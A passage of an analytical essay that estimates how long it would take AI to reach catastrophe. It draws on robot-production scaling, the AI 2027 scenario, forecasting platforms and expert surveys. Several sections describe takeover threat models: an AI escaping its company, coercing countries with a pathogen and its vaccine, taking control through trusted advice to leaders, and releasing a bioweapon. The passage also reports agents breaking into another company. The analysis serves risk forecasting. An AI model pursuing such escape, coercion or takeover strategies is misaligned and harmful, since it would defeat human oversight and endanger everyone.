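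AI 2027 then assumes that if officials in the 1940s could manage such a conversion in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander is sceptical of this step, but he says that the other forecasters have researched the question and that his only grounds for objecting are "vague heuristics".

To cut Willow Run's three years to one, a superintelligence would have to remove two thirds of the time. It could probably eliminate most of the planning, redesigns and mistakes, but it could do much less to speed up pouring foundations, delivering machine tools or waiting for a supplier to expand. If that kind of work took up half of the three years, perfect planning would still leave eighteen months. Ford was also building a bomber that another company had already designed and flown, while a general-purpose robot good enough to replace a line worker doesn't yet exist. However, robots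 could save time on training because they can share what they learn, whereas Ford had to train tens of thousands of people.

For the number of robots this would imply, Alexander refers readers to *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd roughly estimates that, once robots work well enough for people to want them, converted car factories might be producing a billion a year in under five years.

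That is plausible by weight alone. The world makes around 90 million cars a year, and a 1.5-tonne car contains as much material as 20 robots of 75 kilograms each. But comparing weights understates the difficulty, because a robot has far more small, precise moving parts than a car. Gasgoo describes a hand on Apollo 2 that can move in 22 independent ways. A billion robots with two such hands would need motors, gears and sensors to drive 44 billion independent movements, and no car factory makes those parts in anything like that quantity.

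*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, goes beyond the conversion of existing plants to robots building the factories that build robots. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the whole system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The second stage's pace is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

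Suppose factories make 30,000 humanoid robots a year, a round number chosen for illustration. Reaching Todd's billion a year would take an increase of about 33,000 times, or 15 doublings, so the time needed depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Target | Doublings needed | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million robots a year | 8.4 | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
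| 1 billion robots a year | 15 | 15 years | 7.5 years |

Neither column reaches a billion within Todd's five years. Doing so would require output to double every four months. Todd's forecast is faster because it starts by converting the car industry, while the table starts with the much smaller robot industry and lets it grow. Conversion can skip many of the early doublings if the parts are available. Even a tenfold error in current output changes the number of doublings needed by only 3.3.

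The smaller target may be more relevant to the interval. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, so a few years of production at ten million robots a year might replace them, if each robot could do a person's job. Robots can also work through the night. But nobody knows how many robots an independent industrial base would need, and the chip industry depends on many specialised suppliers, any one of which could hold up the rest.

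### The build-up in AI 2027

In AI 2027's racing ending, in which the company continues despite warning signs, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and the physical build-up takes up 2028 and 2029. Lifland described the sequence on AXRP. The AI first directs people to build things, including robots. The robots then build more factories, which make more robots, and the cycle repeats many times. The United States and China both set aside special zones where the automated economy can operate freely, because each government fears that the other will get ahead. By 2030 people may still formally approve decisions, but the AIs run almost everything. The AIs then release a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone, and the industrial base keeps running without human help.

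Even one of the fastest well-known forecasts has at least two years between superintelligence and the deaths. In the same scenario, the deaths come between three and four years after the dangerous hacking of February 2027, and the build-up takes well over half of that time.

Lifland told AXRP that the team had not thought much about the exact timing behind the two-year figure and that robot doubling times are hard to predict. The figure looks short. Reaching ten million robots a year in that time, from the starting output in the example above, would require production to double every three months, about four times as fast as in Forethought's robot factories. AI 2027 therefore depends heavily on converting existing industry.

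But the AI in the story also waits longer than it has to, because it already thinks it is safe from human interference. An AI that felt less secure might attack with a smaller base and worse odds. If people noticed the danger during the build-up and tried to reverse the build-up, they could prompt an earlier attack, so using the time it takes to build robots to intervene carries some risk.

### Whether an AI needs robots at all

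In AI 2027, the AI kills people with a disease, and robots play little part in this. It needs the robots in the years afterwards, to keep the power on once the engineers are dead. An attacker that did not care about surviving could do without them.

Most AIs with long-term goals would care about keeping the electricity on, since they can't pursue anything without it, but a human terrorist might not. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a model of late 2025 could already offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons, more than a year before AI hacking becomes dangerous. Help with a design falls far short of producing and spreading something that could end civilisation, and people would still have to do the laboratory work. Still, forecasts of robot production have almost no bearing on the interval for this sort of catastrophe.

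An AI that does want to survive might keep some people alive to work for it. On AXRP, Lifland recalled another scenario, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in which an AI that has escaped its company releases a pathogen it already has vaccines for and gives them only to countries that agree to help it. He found such strategies possible but harder than staying inside the company. A plague would kill people regardless of their occupation, so an AI that killed a large part of the population this way could easily lose the few firms that make some essential chemical or lens for chip factories. The survivors would also have every reason to sabotage it. Lee's objection also applies here, since he thinks an AI would need tens of millions of cooperative people.

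A more plausible route involves no violence at first. Lifland argues that an AI that its company trusts has little reason to escape, because the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips and an escaped AI would fall behind those that stayed. If it stays, its advice becomes so much better than anyone else's that within months it may be making nearly all the company's strategic decisions. Governments adopt it for the same reason. It can then get the most powerful people in the world to do what it wants, including building its robots. In Forethought's first stage, people working under AI direction produce ten times as much, which suggests that this arrangement could be very productive.

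This is what Lifland means when he places the point of no return at the end of 2027. Nobody has died, and people still do all the physical work, but they can no longer take back control. In principle they could hold a general strike, which an AI without robots could not counter. But they would first have to realize and agree that something was wrong, while the AI was advising their leaders and the economy was booming.

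The argument is weaker if several companies have AIs of similar ability. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that if three companies were level, each AI would influence only about a third of the government. Lifland thought one company would probably gain more of the government's trust than the others, but he wasn't sure. He also agreed that other AIs could help to watch for one that had gone wrong, provided they hadn't gone wrong too. There is no direct evidence on any of this, because no government has yet handed its decisions to an AI. There is better evidence that an AI would need robots to survive without people, since people maintain the power grid today, but an AI in charge of willing people wouldn't face that problem.

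Which of these views is used changes the interval more than most disagreements about robots do. The table applies each view to AI 2027's dates, counting from the dangerous hacking of February 2027.

| What is enough for a catastrophe | What ends the interval | Length in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone and surviving without them | A self-sustaining robot workforce, by 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
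| Permanent control through human institutions | Superintelligence, December 2027 | About 10 months |
| A pandemic from an attacker who doesn't need to survive | The ability to make and spread a suitable pathogen | No date given; possibly zero |

Slower robot production lengthens only the first of these. If output started at 30,000 a year when superintelligence arrived, doubled annually and had to reach ten million, the build-up would take more than eight years instead of two. The interval in the first row would then grow to about nine years, while the interval in the second row would stay at ten months.

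## Estimates from forecasting platforms

Most of the takeoff forecasts so far come from a few small teams who read and respond to each other's work. Forecasting platforms are a useful check because they draw on more people, although none of their forecasters has yet received a score on a question like this one.

Metaculus users enter a probability or, for a date or a number, a probability curve. The site's "community prediction" is the median of these forecasts, with extra weight on recent ones, so a few extreme forecasts barely change it. Metaculus scores users once the outcomes are known. As its *Less Noise, More Truth* points out, the site is not a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes.

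Metaculus's community prediction has worked well on ordinary questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.108. This score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so zero is perfect and someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25. But Metaculus was only about six years old then, so none of those forecasts can have been made more than about six years ahead.

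The question that casens posted on the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence stays open until 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200, or sooner if superintelligence comes sooner. Someone who expects a six-month gap might get a score in 2028, while someone who expects thirty years must wait until at least the late 2050s. In the meantime, neither gets the feedback that helps forecasters improve. Points on a website may also be a weak incentive to forecast superintelligence accurately. Metaculus also has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), and no forecaster would be alive to receive a score if the answer were yes. That question stood at 1% with 168 forecasters in a copy of the site from October 2026.

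### From weakly general AI to superintelligence

The question from casens is the closest of any platform question to measuring this interval. The table gives its values over two years, alongside the companion question on a superintelligent oracle, which only has to answer questions.

| Date of copy | Median gap to superintelligence | Quartiles | Forecasters | Median gap to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
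| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 and 141.6 | 283 | 19.7 months |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.15 and 120 | 320 | |
| October 2025 | 32.6 months | 9.46 and 135 | 332 | 22.4 months |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.45 and 117 | 357 | |

(The quartiles for October 2025 come from a copy made a few days after the one with the median, when the median was 32.8 months.)

The latest median forecast for the gap is about two years and four months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from eight and a half months to nearly ten years. The copy of the forecast used here predates the AI Futures Project's November update, so the current median may well be lower.

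Most of the fall happened between November 2024 and July 2025. AI 2027 came out during those months and may have changed some forecasters' minds, but the data don't show whether it did. Over the same period, the median on casens' question dropped by a year, but the probability forecasters gave to a gap of more than fifty years rose from 10.7% to 12.1%.

The end point is more demanding than the word "superintelligence" might suggest. Under the question's definition, the AI must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best people in the field. The examples include Nobel-level science, cooking, psychotherapy and professional sport. An AI qualifies if it can learn a task within seven days, or design another system that does it, such as a football-playing robot. The AI Futures Project's tests for superintelligence involve only work that a person could do remotely.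 By the question's definition, the 28 months include time for AI to gain many physical skills, but not to build robots in any quantity.

### The tests for weakly general and general AI

For the start point, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass. As The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains, a single system must have all the skills and be able to explain what it is doing. It must handle the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and pass a conversation test of the kind once required for a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.

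The median date of September 2027 looks oddly late, because current models can already do school mathematics. The resolution criteria may explain the late date. They require the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and data drawn from much of the internet probably contains more. Someone may have to prepare a system specially to meet the criteria, and AI companies have little reason to do so. If the official start date comes long after AI has the relevant abilities, the measured gap to superintelligence will be too short.

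The crowd's median forecast for this date has also shifted by decades. It was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 in mid-2022 and, by July 2023, January 2026, which has now passed without the question resolving. In the two years since late 2024, the median has moved only from 2 October 2027 to 3 September 2027.

For general AI, the full criteria appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a market where people bet play money. Like the weaker milestone, it requires a single system, which must do four things:

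- pass a two-hour conversation test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware

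One successful demonstration of the assembly is enough. The question can also resolve through a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The assembly test is a low bar for "general" AI, since being able to build one model car is far from being able to do every manual job. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance in April 2026 that the system that meets the criteria won't deserve to be called AGI, although only seven people had traded.

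During 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI became about three years earlier. According to Manifold, the median was May 2033 on 24 December 2025. It was 8 November 2030 in the October 2026 copy, and by early December the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. Users had listed the AI Futures Project's November update on the page as a reason for an earlier date. The forecasters are therefore partly reacting to the modellers, so their agreement with the modellers is weaker evidence than if they had reached their view independently.

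### Two dates that seem not to fit

In the October 2026 copy, the median for general AI falls 38 months after the median for weakly general AI. Adding the 28-month gap to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before general AI. Under the definitions, superintelligence can't come before general AI, because an AI that can do any human task can build the model car required for general AI.

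The mismatch was far larger in October 2025. Anthony's question then had a median of 17 October 2027, and the one for general AI had a median of June 2033, 68 months later. The gap to superintelligence was 33 months, less than half as long.

Part of this mismatch is an artefact, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Fitting smooth curves to the quartiles and treating the start date and the gap as independent puts the October 2026 median for superintelligence in about early 2032, well after general AI. The same rough calculation with the October 2025 figures gives mid-2033, which is also the date forecast for general AI. This effect can therefore account for the 2026 mismatch, but the 2025 figures would still leave no time between the two milestones. It also explains less if late starts tend to go with slow takeoffs, as they do in the AI Futures Model. If later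 starts always went with slower takeoffs, the 2026 estimate would return to January 2030.

The questions also have different forecasters. Even if everyone who answered the gap question had also answered the one on general AI, they would make up less than a fifth of its forecasters. People who seek out a question about superintelligence may expect it sooner than most. This is hard to test directly because Metaculus doesn't publish separate forecasts for people who answered both questions, but the oracle question shows how much a small group can distort the figures. In October 2025 its upper quartile was 159 months, against 135 for full superintelligence. An AI that only answers questions should not take longer to arrive than one that can do everything, unless the standard for its answers is unusually high. The oracle question had 233 forecasters in early 2025 and 240 that October, and its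 upper quartile rose by five years over those months.

The formal definitions make the mismatch worse, because they require far more physical skill for superintelligence than for general AI. The mismatch could still come from forecasters using their own informal definitions. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as a brilliant mind in a data centre might expect it before a robot can assemble an intricate model kit.

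The robot test is probably a large part of why the forecast for general AI lagged so far behind in 2025, since it is the most obvious difference between general and weakly general AI. Rapid progress in robotics would then also explain why the forecast for general AI moved three years earlier in 2026 while the one for weakly general AI barely changed. General AI also has a stricter conversation test, so robots may not be the whole explanation. If the other two medians haven't changed since October, the visible mismatch is now only about three months, which the arithmetic easily explains.

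On this reading, the 28 months are mostly a forecast about thinking ability, whatever the small print requires.

### Bets on a fast takeoff

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* is closer to what modellers disagree about, but few people trade on it. A takeoff counts as fast if, within six months of AGI, superintelligence arrives and causes major disruption. In March 2025, 16 traders gave this a 42% chance of happening before 2030. By February 2026, there were 20 traders and the chance had fallen to 20%.

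That 20% also requires AGI to arrive before 2030, so the traders' chance of a fast takeoff once AGI exists is higher. They may therefore consider a fast takeoff somewhat more likely than the Metaculus forecasters do, who give a one in four chance of a gap shorter than eight and a half months, whenever it begins. But the market's prices are inconsistent. The chances of "before 2030" and "after 2030 or never" should add up to 100%, but in March 2025 they added up to 118%. In February 2026, prices still implied a 1.3% chance that the takeoff had happened before 2025. On a busy market, traders would have corrected these errors for an easy profit.

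An even smaller market, Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033*, had seven traders in March 2026. They put a 24% chance on progress fast enough to indicate a real self-improvement loop.

Metaculus has a more promising way to get feedback. In June 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a set of questions on milestones from the AI 2027 scenario, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The AI 2027 team helped with the questions, and by July 2026 Metaculus listed 16 of them. Most of the scenario takes place before 2028, so forecasters can find out fairly soon whether they were right about its early steps, although this won't establish how long the last steps take.

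### Questions on hacking and robots

Platforms' questions about the start of the interval are mostly about damage. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered attacks before 2025 that used language models in some important way, and more than a hundred people made forecasts. It resolved as no, by which time the community prediction had fallen to 0.4%. That final figure shows little forecasting skill, because forecasters on the last day could see that no such attack had happened. A narrower question on the RAND research organisation's platform, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), collected 327 forecasts from 67 people about critical infrastructure in the G20 countries. It opened and resolved within seven months. Questions this short are much better for learning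 who forecasts well, but the damage they cover depends on attackers' choices and victims' defences as well as on what AI can do.

Manifold's market *AI system exists that has significant CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk* is about ability itself. An AI also counts if it makes non-experts significantly better at sophisticated cyberattacks, though the title doesn't mention them. In June 2025 the market gave a 57% chance that such a system would exist by January 2026 and 75% by January 2027. Only four people had traded on it, so these probabilities reflect very few opinions.

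Forecasts of accidents are more relevant to anyone who hopes to learn from an early failure. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 40% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. It showed an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a major American blackout before 2028. So forecasters thought a serious accident was likely within about six years. Their median gap would put superintelligence within the same period, but they didn't forecast which would come first.

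Most robot questions on Metaculus have few forecasters, but *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* has 112. In July 2026 they gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. Low prices would not guarantee large sales. As of October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected a total of about 3.5 million to be sold for household work before 2031. That total is about a third of the ten million a year that might begin to replace the people today's AIs depend on, although it excludes factory robots.

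In early December 2026, 16 forecasters on Metaculus put the date at which general-purpose robots can build a small house on their own at August 2032. That is 28 months after the current median for general AI, which must be able to assemble a model car, and about five years after the median for weakly general AI. A separate group of 31 gave an 80% chance that, before 2031, some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. AI 2027 compares this sort of build-up to wartime bomber production, but in its scenario the build-up is complete by then.

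The crowd seems to expect slower growth in the physical economy than some modellers do. In the October 2026 copy, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. At 7.4% a year, an economy takes almost ten years to double, while Binder thinks a fully automated one could double in about one year. Only 35 people had answered, and their idea of AGI may have been as modest as a system that passes the model-car test.

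## Expert surveys and individual expert estimates

AI researchers have mostly given later dates than Metaculus forecasters and have put the milestones in a different order. The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

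### One event, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of 1,714 people estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Another group of 774 estimated when the same would be true of every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

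Automating every task and automating every occupation are nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart, but suggest some possible reasons. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may imagine employers replacing their staff, although both groups were told to consider only what was feasible. The occupations group had also just estimated when the work of surgeons and truck drivers could be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

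The raw answers show the same gap between tasks and occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. When AI Impacts instead asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answers were 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Opinion on occupations was also polarised, with many people giving a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others giving one near 100%. The 2116 date therefore falls between two groups and may not represent either. Adamczewski's preferred summary merges the two questions and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

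The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. People asked for the year matching a given probability expected machines to beat humans at every task in 17 years, while people asked for the probability by a given year expected it to take 34. Because wording can shift a forecast this much, a gap of five or ten years between two milestones in a survey means little unless the questions are very similar.

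### The order of the milestones in 2023

The researchers also estimated when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading AI company could build a system to do the task within a year if it wanted to. About 250 people answered each question. The table shows the milestones most relevant to the interval. Milestones without an exact year are placed according to their order in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

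| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | By 2028 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | By 2028 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee; assemble any LEGO set | By 2033 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | By 2033, but after laundry and LEGO |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 2040 |
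| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 2042 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 |
| Fully automate the job of AI researcher | After 2050 |
| Fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The researchers expected a robot electrician two years before an AI that could write a good paper in their own field. The takeoff models use the opposite order, with AI research automated first and robots arriving last. AI Impacts also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category of answer was "computer and mathematical", with 91 suggestions. People may see the hard parts of their own work more clearly than those of an electrician's.

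The list also contradicts itself. A machine that beat people at every task in 2047 would be better than them at AI research, yet the date for automating the AI researcher's job falls after 2050. (It had been even later. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey put it about a quarter of a century later still.)

At least two of the computer-based milestones have probably arrived early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Such tasks should include fine-tuning a language model. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was finding unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, although the survey question also required a patch.

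No robot can wire a house alone yet. By early 2022, AI had already moved faster than AI Impacts' 2016 survey forecast in text and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing. If a robot electrician still arrives in 2040, it will probably come many years after an AI that can write a good machine-learning paper, instead of two years before it. The survey that gave the 2040 date therefore placed the early milestones too late and probably had the order wrong. Correcting only those errors would lengthen the gap between the early milestones and capable robots.

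In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 edition of the survey should be out soon. The 2023 results still seem to be the latest published.

### From human-level to vastly better

One question in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* comes close to asking about takeoff speed. Respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, then estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty. The median answers from 282 people were 10% and 60%.

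A smooth curve through those two points has a median of about 19 years, compared with 28 months for the gap in the Metaculus question from casens. The difference is surprising because the survey's starting point already includes physical work, so these researchers expected about two more decades to pass after robots could do everything. The end point is also fairly easy to reach, since the question counted machines that were vastly cheaper as well as ones that were vastly more capable.

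These answers have hardly changed. The median for two years was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median for thirty years rose only from 50% to 60%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, whose respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. This stability could mean that the researchers have a settled view, or that few of them had thought much about the question. The second explanation fits with the 2023 survey, in which only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive.

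Another group of 299 people rated the argument for a fast takeoff, that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely. So the typical researcher in 2023 didn't expect a fast takeoff but took the possibility seriously.

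### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. Panellists put in more effort than people usually do in surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds.

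LEAP's eighth round ran in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for two milestones that can mark the start and end of a gap. The first is an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The second is artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defines as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of employing them. To avoid disputes over whether a system meets this definition, LEAP asked when most panellists would agree that one did.

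| | Eight-hour software tasks | General AI, if before 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 | 19 years |

These gaps of about twenty years don't include any time for robots. But they start from an early milestone, because a company could have an AI that reliably does a day's programming and still need its human programmers. The dates for general AI assume that it arrives this century, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% would delay the experts' median to the late 2050s.

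The experts' forecast for the start of the gap already looks too late. LEAP also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If that length doubled every six months, it would reach eight hours around the start of 2027, three years before the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks.

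An earlier survey round on AI research missed by more. Experts expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Progress that experts expected to take five years had taken a few months, although the benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

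Superforecasters have no better record than experts on AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the probabilities both groups gave in an earlier tournament on existential risks with the scores AI went on to achieve. Experts had given the outcome on a competition mathematics test a 21% chance, and superforecasters 9%. On a broad knowledge test, the figures were 25% and 7%. These results are a reason to discount both groups' dates for coding, but a weaker reason to discount their dates for general AI. Someone who underestimates test scores might still be right that high scores don't quickly turn into the ability to do whole jobs. In that case, coding would arrive earlier than forecast but general AI would not, so the gap between them would be even longer than twenty years.

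The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI's impact are slowly rising. Panelists place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Experts gave an 11% chance to level 10, an outcome that is hard to reconcile with AI still needing people for most things.

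One of LEAP's best-known figures is 23%, the share of panellists whom experts expected to choose "rapid" progress in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* reported the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a discrepancy that *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out. The two can differ because someone who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

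### The yearly AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs an annual open survey in which anyone can predict benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and other measures for the year ahead. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. LEAP's experts gave a much later date, 2050, for a milestone that is easier in some ways, since the AI only has to beat 90% of professionals.

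Much of that difference probably comes from who takes part. People who forecast AI benchmarks for fun are likely to follow AI closely and think it important. This doesn't make them wrong, and their short-term record is better than LEAP's. Their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

But accurate forecasts of the next year don't seem to depend on having the right long-term view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* split the respondents into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the later group's slight advantage could be chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take several decades. Their timelines are far apart because they disagree about what will follow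 from better benchmark scores, and another year of scores would do little to settle that. The respondents had a mixed record in predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models.

### OpenAI's 18 months

AI companies also publish targets. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research 18 months later, by March 2028.

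On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The automated researcher would also be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's data support the claim about the intern, with some limits. Before June 2026, its agents' total running time was less than its researchers' working time, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But running time measures effort rather than output, since an agent may spend an afternoon on something a person would finish in twenty minutes. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully over the previous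 six months.

In the same data, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. That choice takes research taste, which determines the length of takeoff in the AI Futures Model. OpenAI warns that as AI takes over more of the work, the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck, and that a shortage of chips may also matter more.

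A target is not a forecast, and companies have reason to announce ambitious targets because these attract investors and staff. Meeting the first target on time makes the second only somewhat more credible, because OpenAI both set the test and judged the result. The second date could also slip for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and moved part of its work onto more tightly restricted computers. More pauses like that would lengthen the time between the AI intern and the AI researcher, giving people more time to study the intern's mistakes.

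The 18 months also cover less than a full takeoff. They start with a system that works under direction, which is much less capable than an automated coder, and end with an AI researcher that OpenAI expects to work under human supervision. Any superintelligence would come later.

### Individuals who separate the milestones

In July 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was about a 25% chance that within four years AI would be able to do everything needed to run an AI company. That includes writing code, designing experiments and making business decisions, so it is a more demanding milestone than OpenAI's automated researcher. Greenblatt made this estimate before the 2026 measurements, which have moved most forecasts earlier.

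Cotra expects a self-sustaining robot workforce in ten years, or about 2036, and Lee expects one in fifty, or about 2076. Lee's date is close to the 2073 that Adamczewski got from the researchers' answers on full automation. Cotra and Lee agree on the definition, so differing definitions don't explain the gap. Lee's estimate is longer mainly because he expects human hands and local knowledge to remain necessary in a great many places, while Cotra expects AI to speed up the development and production of robots.

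Erdil also expects a long wait, but earlier in the interval, because he and Barnett doubt that software can improve very far without more chips.

### The case for decades

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for long gaps in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control.

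"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides technological change into several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. Each step has its own speed limit, so inventing methods faster doesn't remove the limits on the later steps. The paper's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when factories had new layouts with a motor at each machine, and managers and workers had learned new ways to organise production.

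Some of the limits come from safety. Developers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on real roads over many years, because a car that handles ordinary traffic well may still fail in rare situations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm to need the same gradual real-world testing, and expect regulators to require it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as others describe it, is a useful idea. They argue that AI alone should be compared with people using AI, because people already use computers to do things that no unaided human could and will use AI in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, two abilities that matter for a takeover. They think the important question is how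 much power people give to AI systems, which people can decide separately from how capable the systems are.

This argument gives little reason to expect the interval to start later, because a criminal who wants to use AI for hacking needs no regulator's approval and can tolerate many failures. It is strongest for the end of the interval, when a self-sustaining robot workforce would have to operate in mines, power stations and chip factories designed for people. Electrification is a good comparison for that stage. If the argument about persuasion is also correct, an AI without robots would find it harder to get people to do its physical work, which would make the interval even longer.

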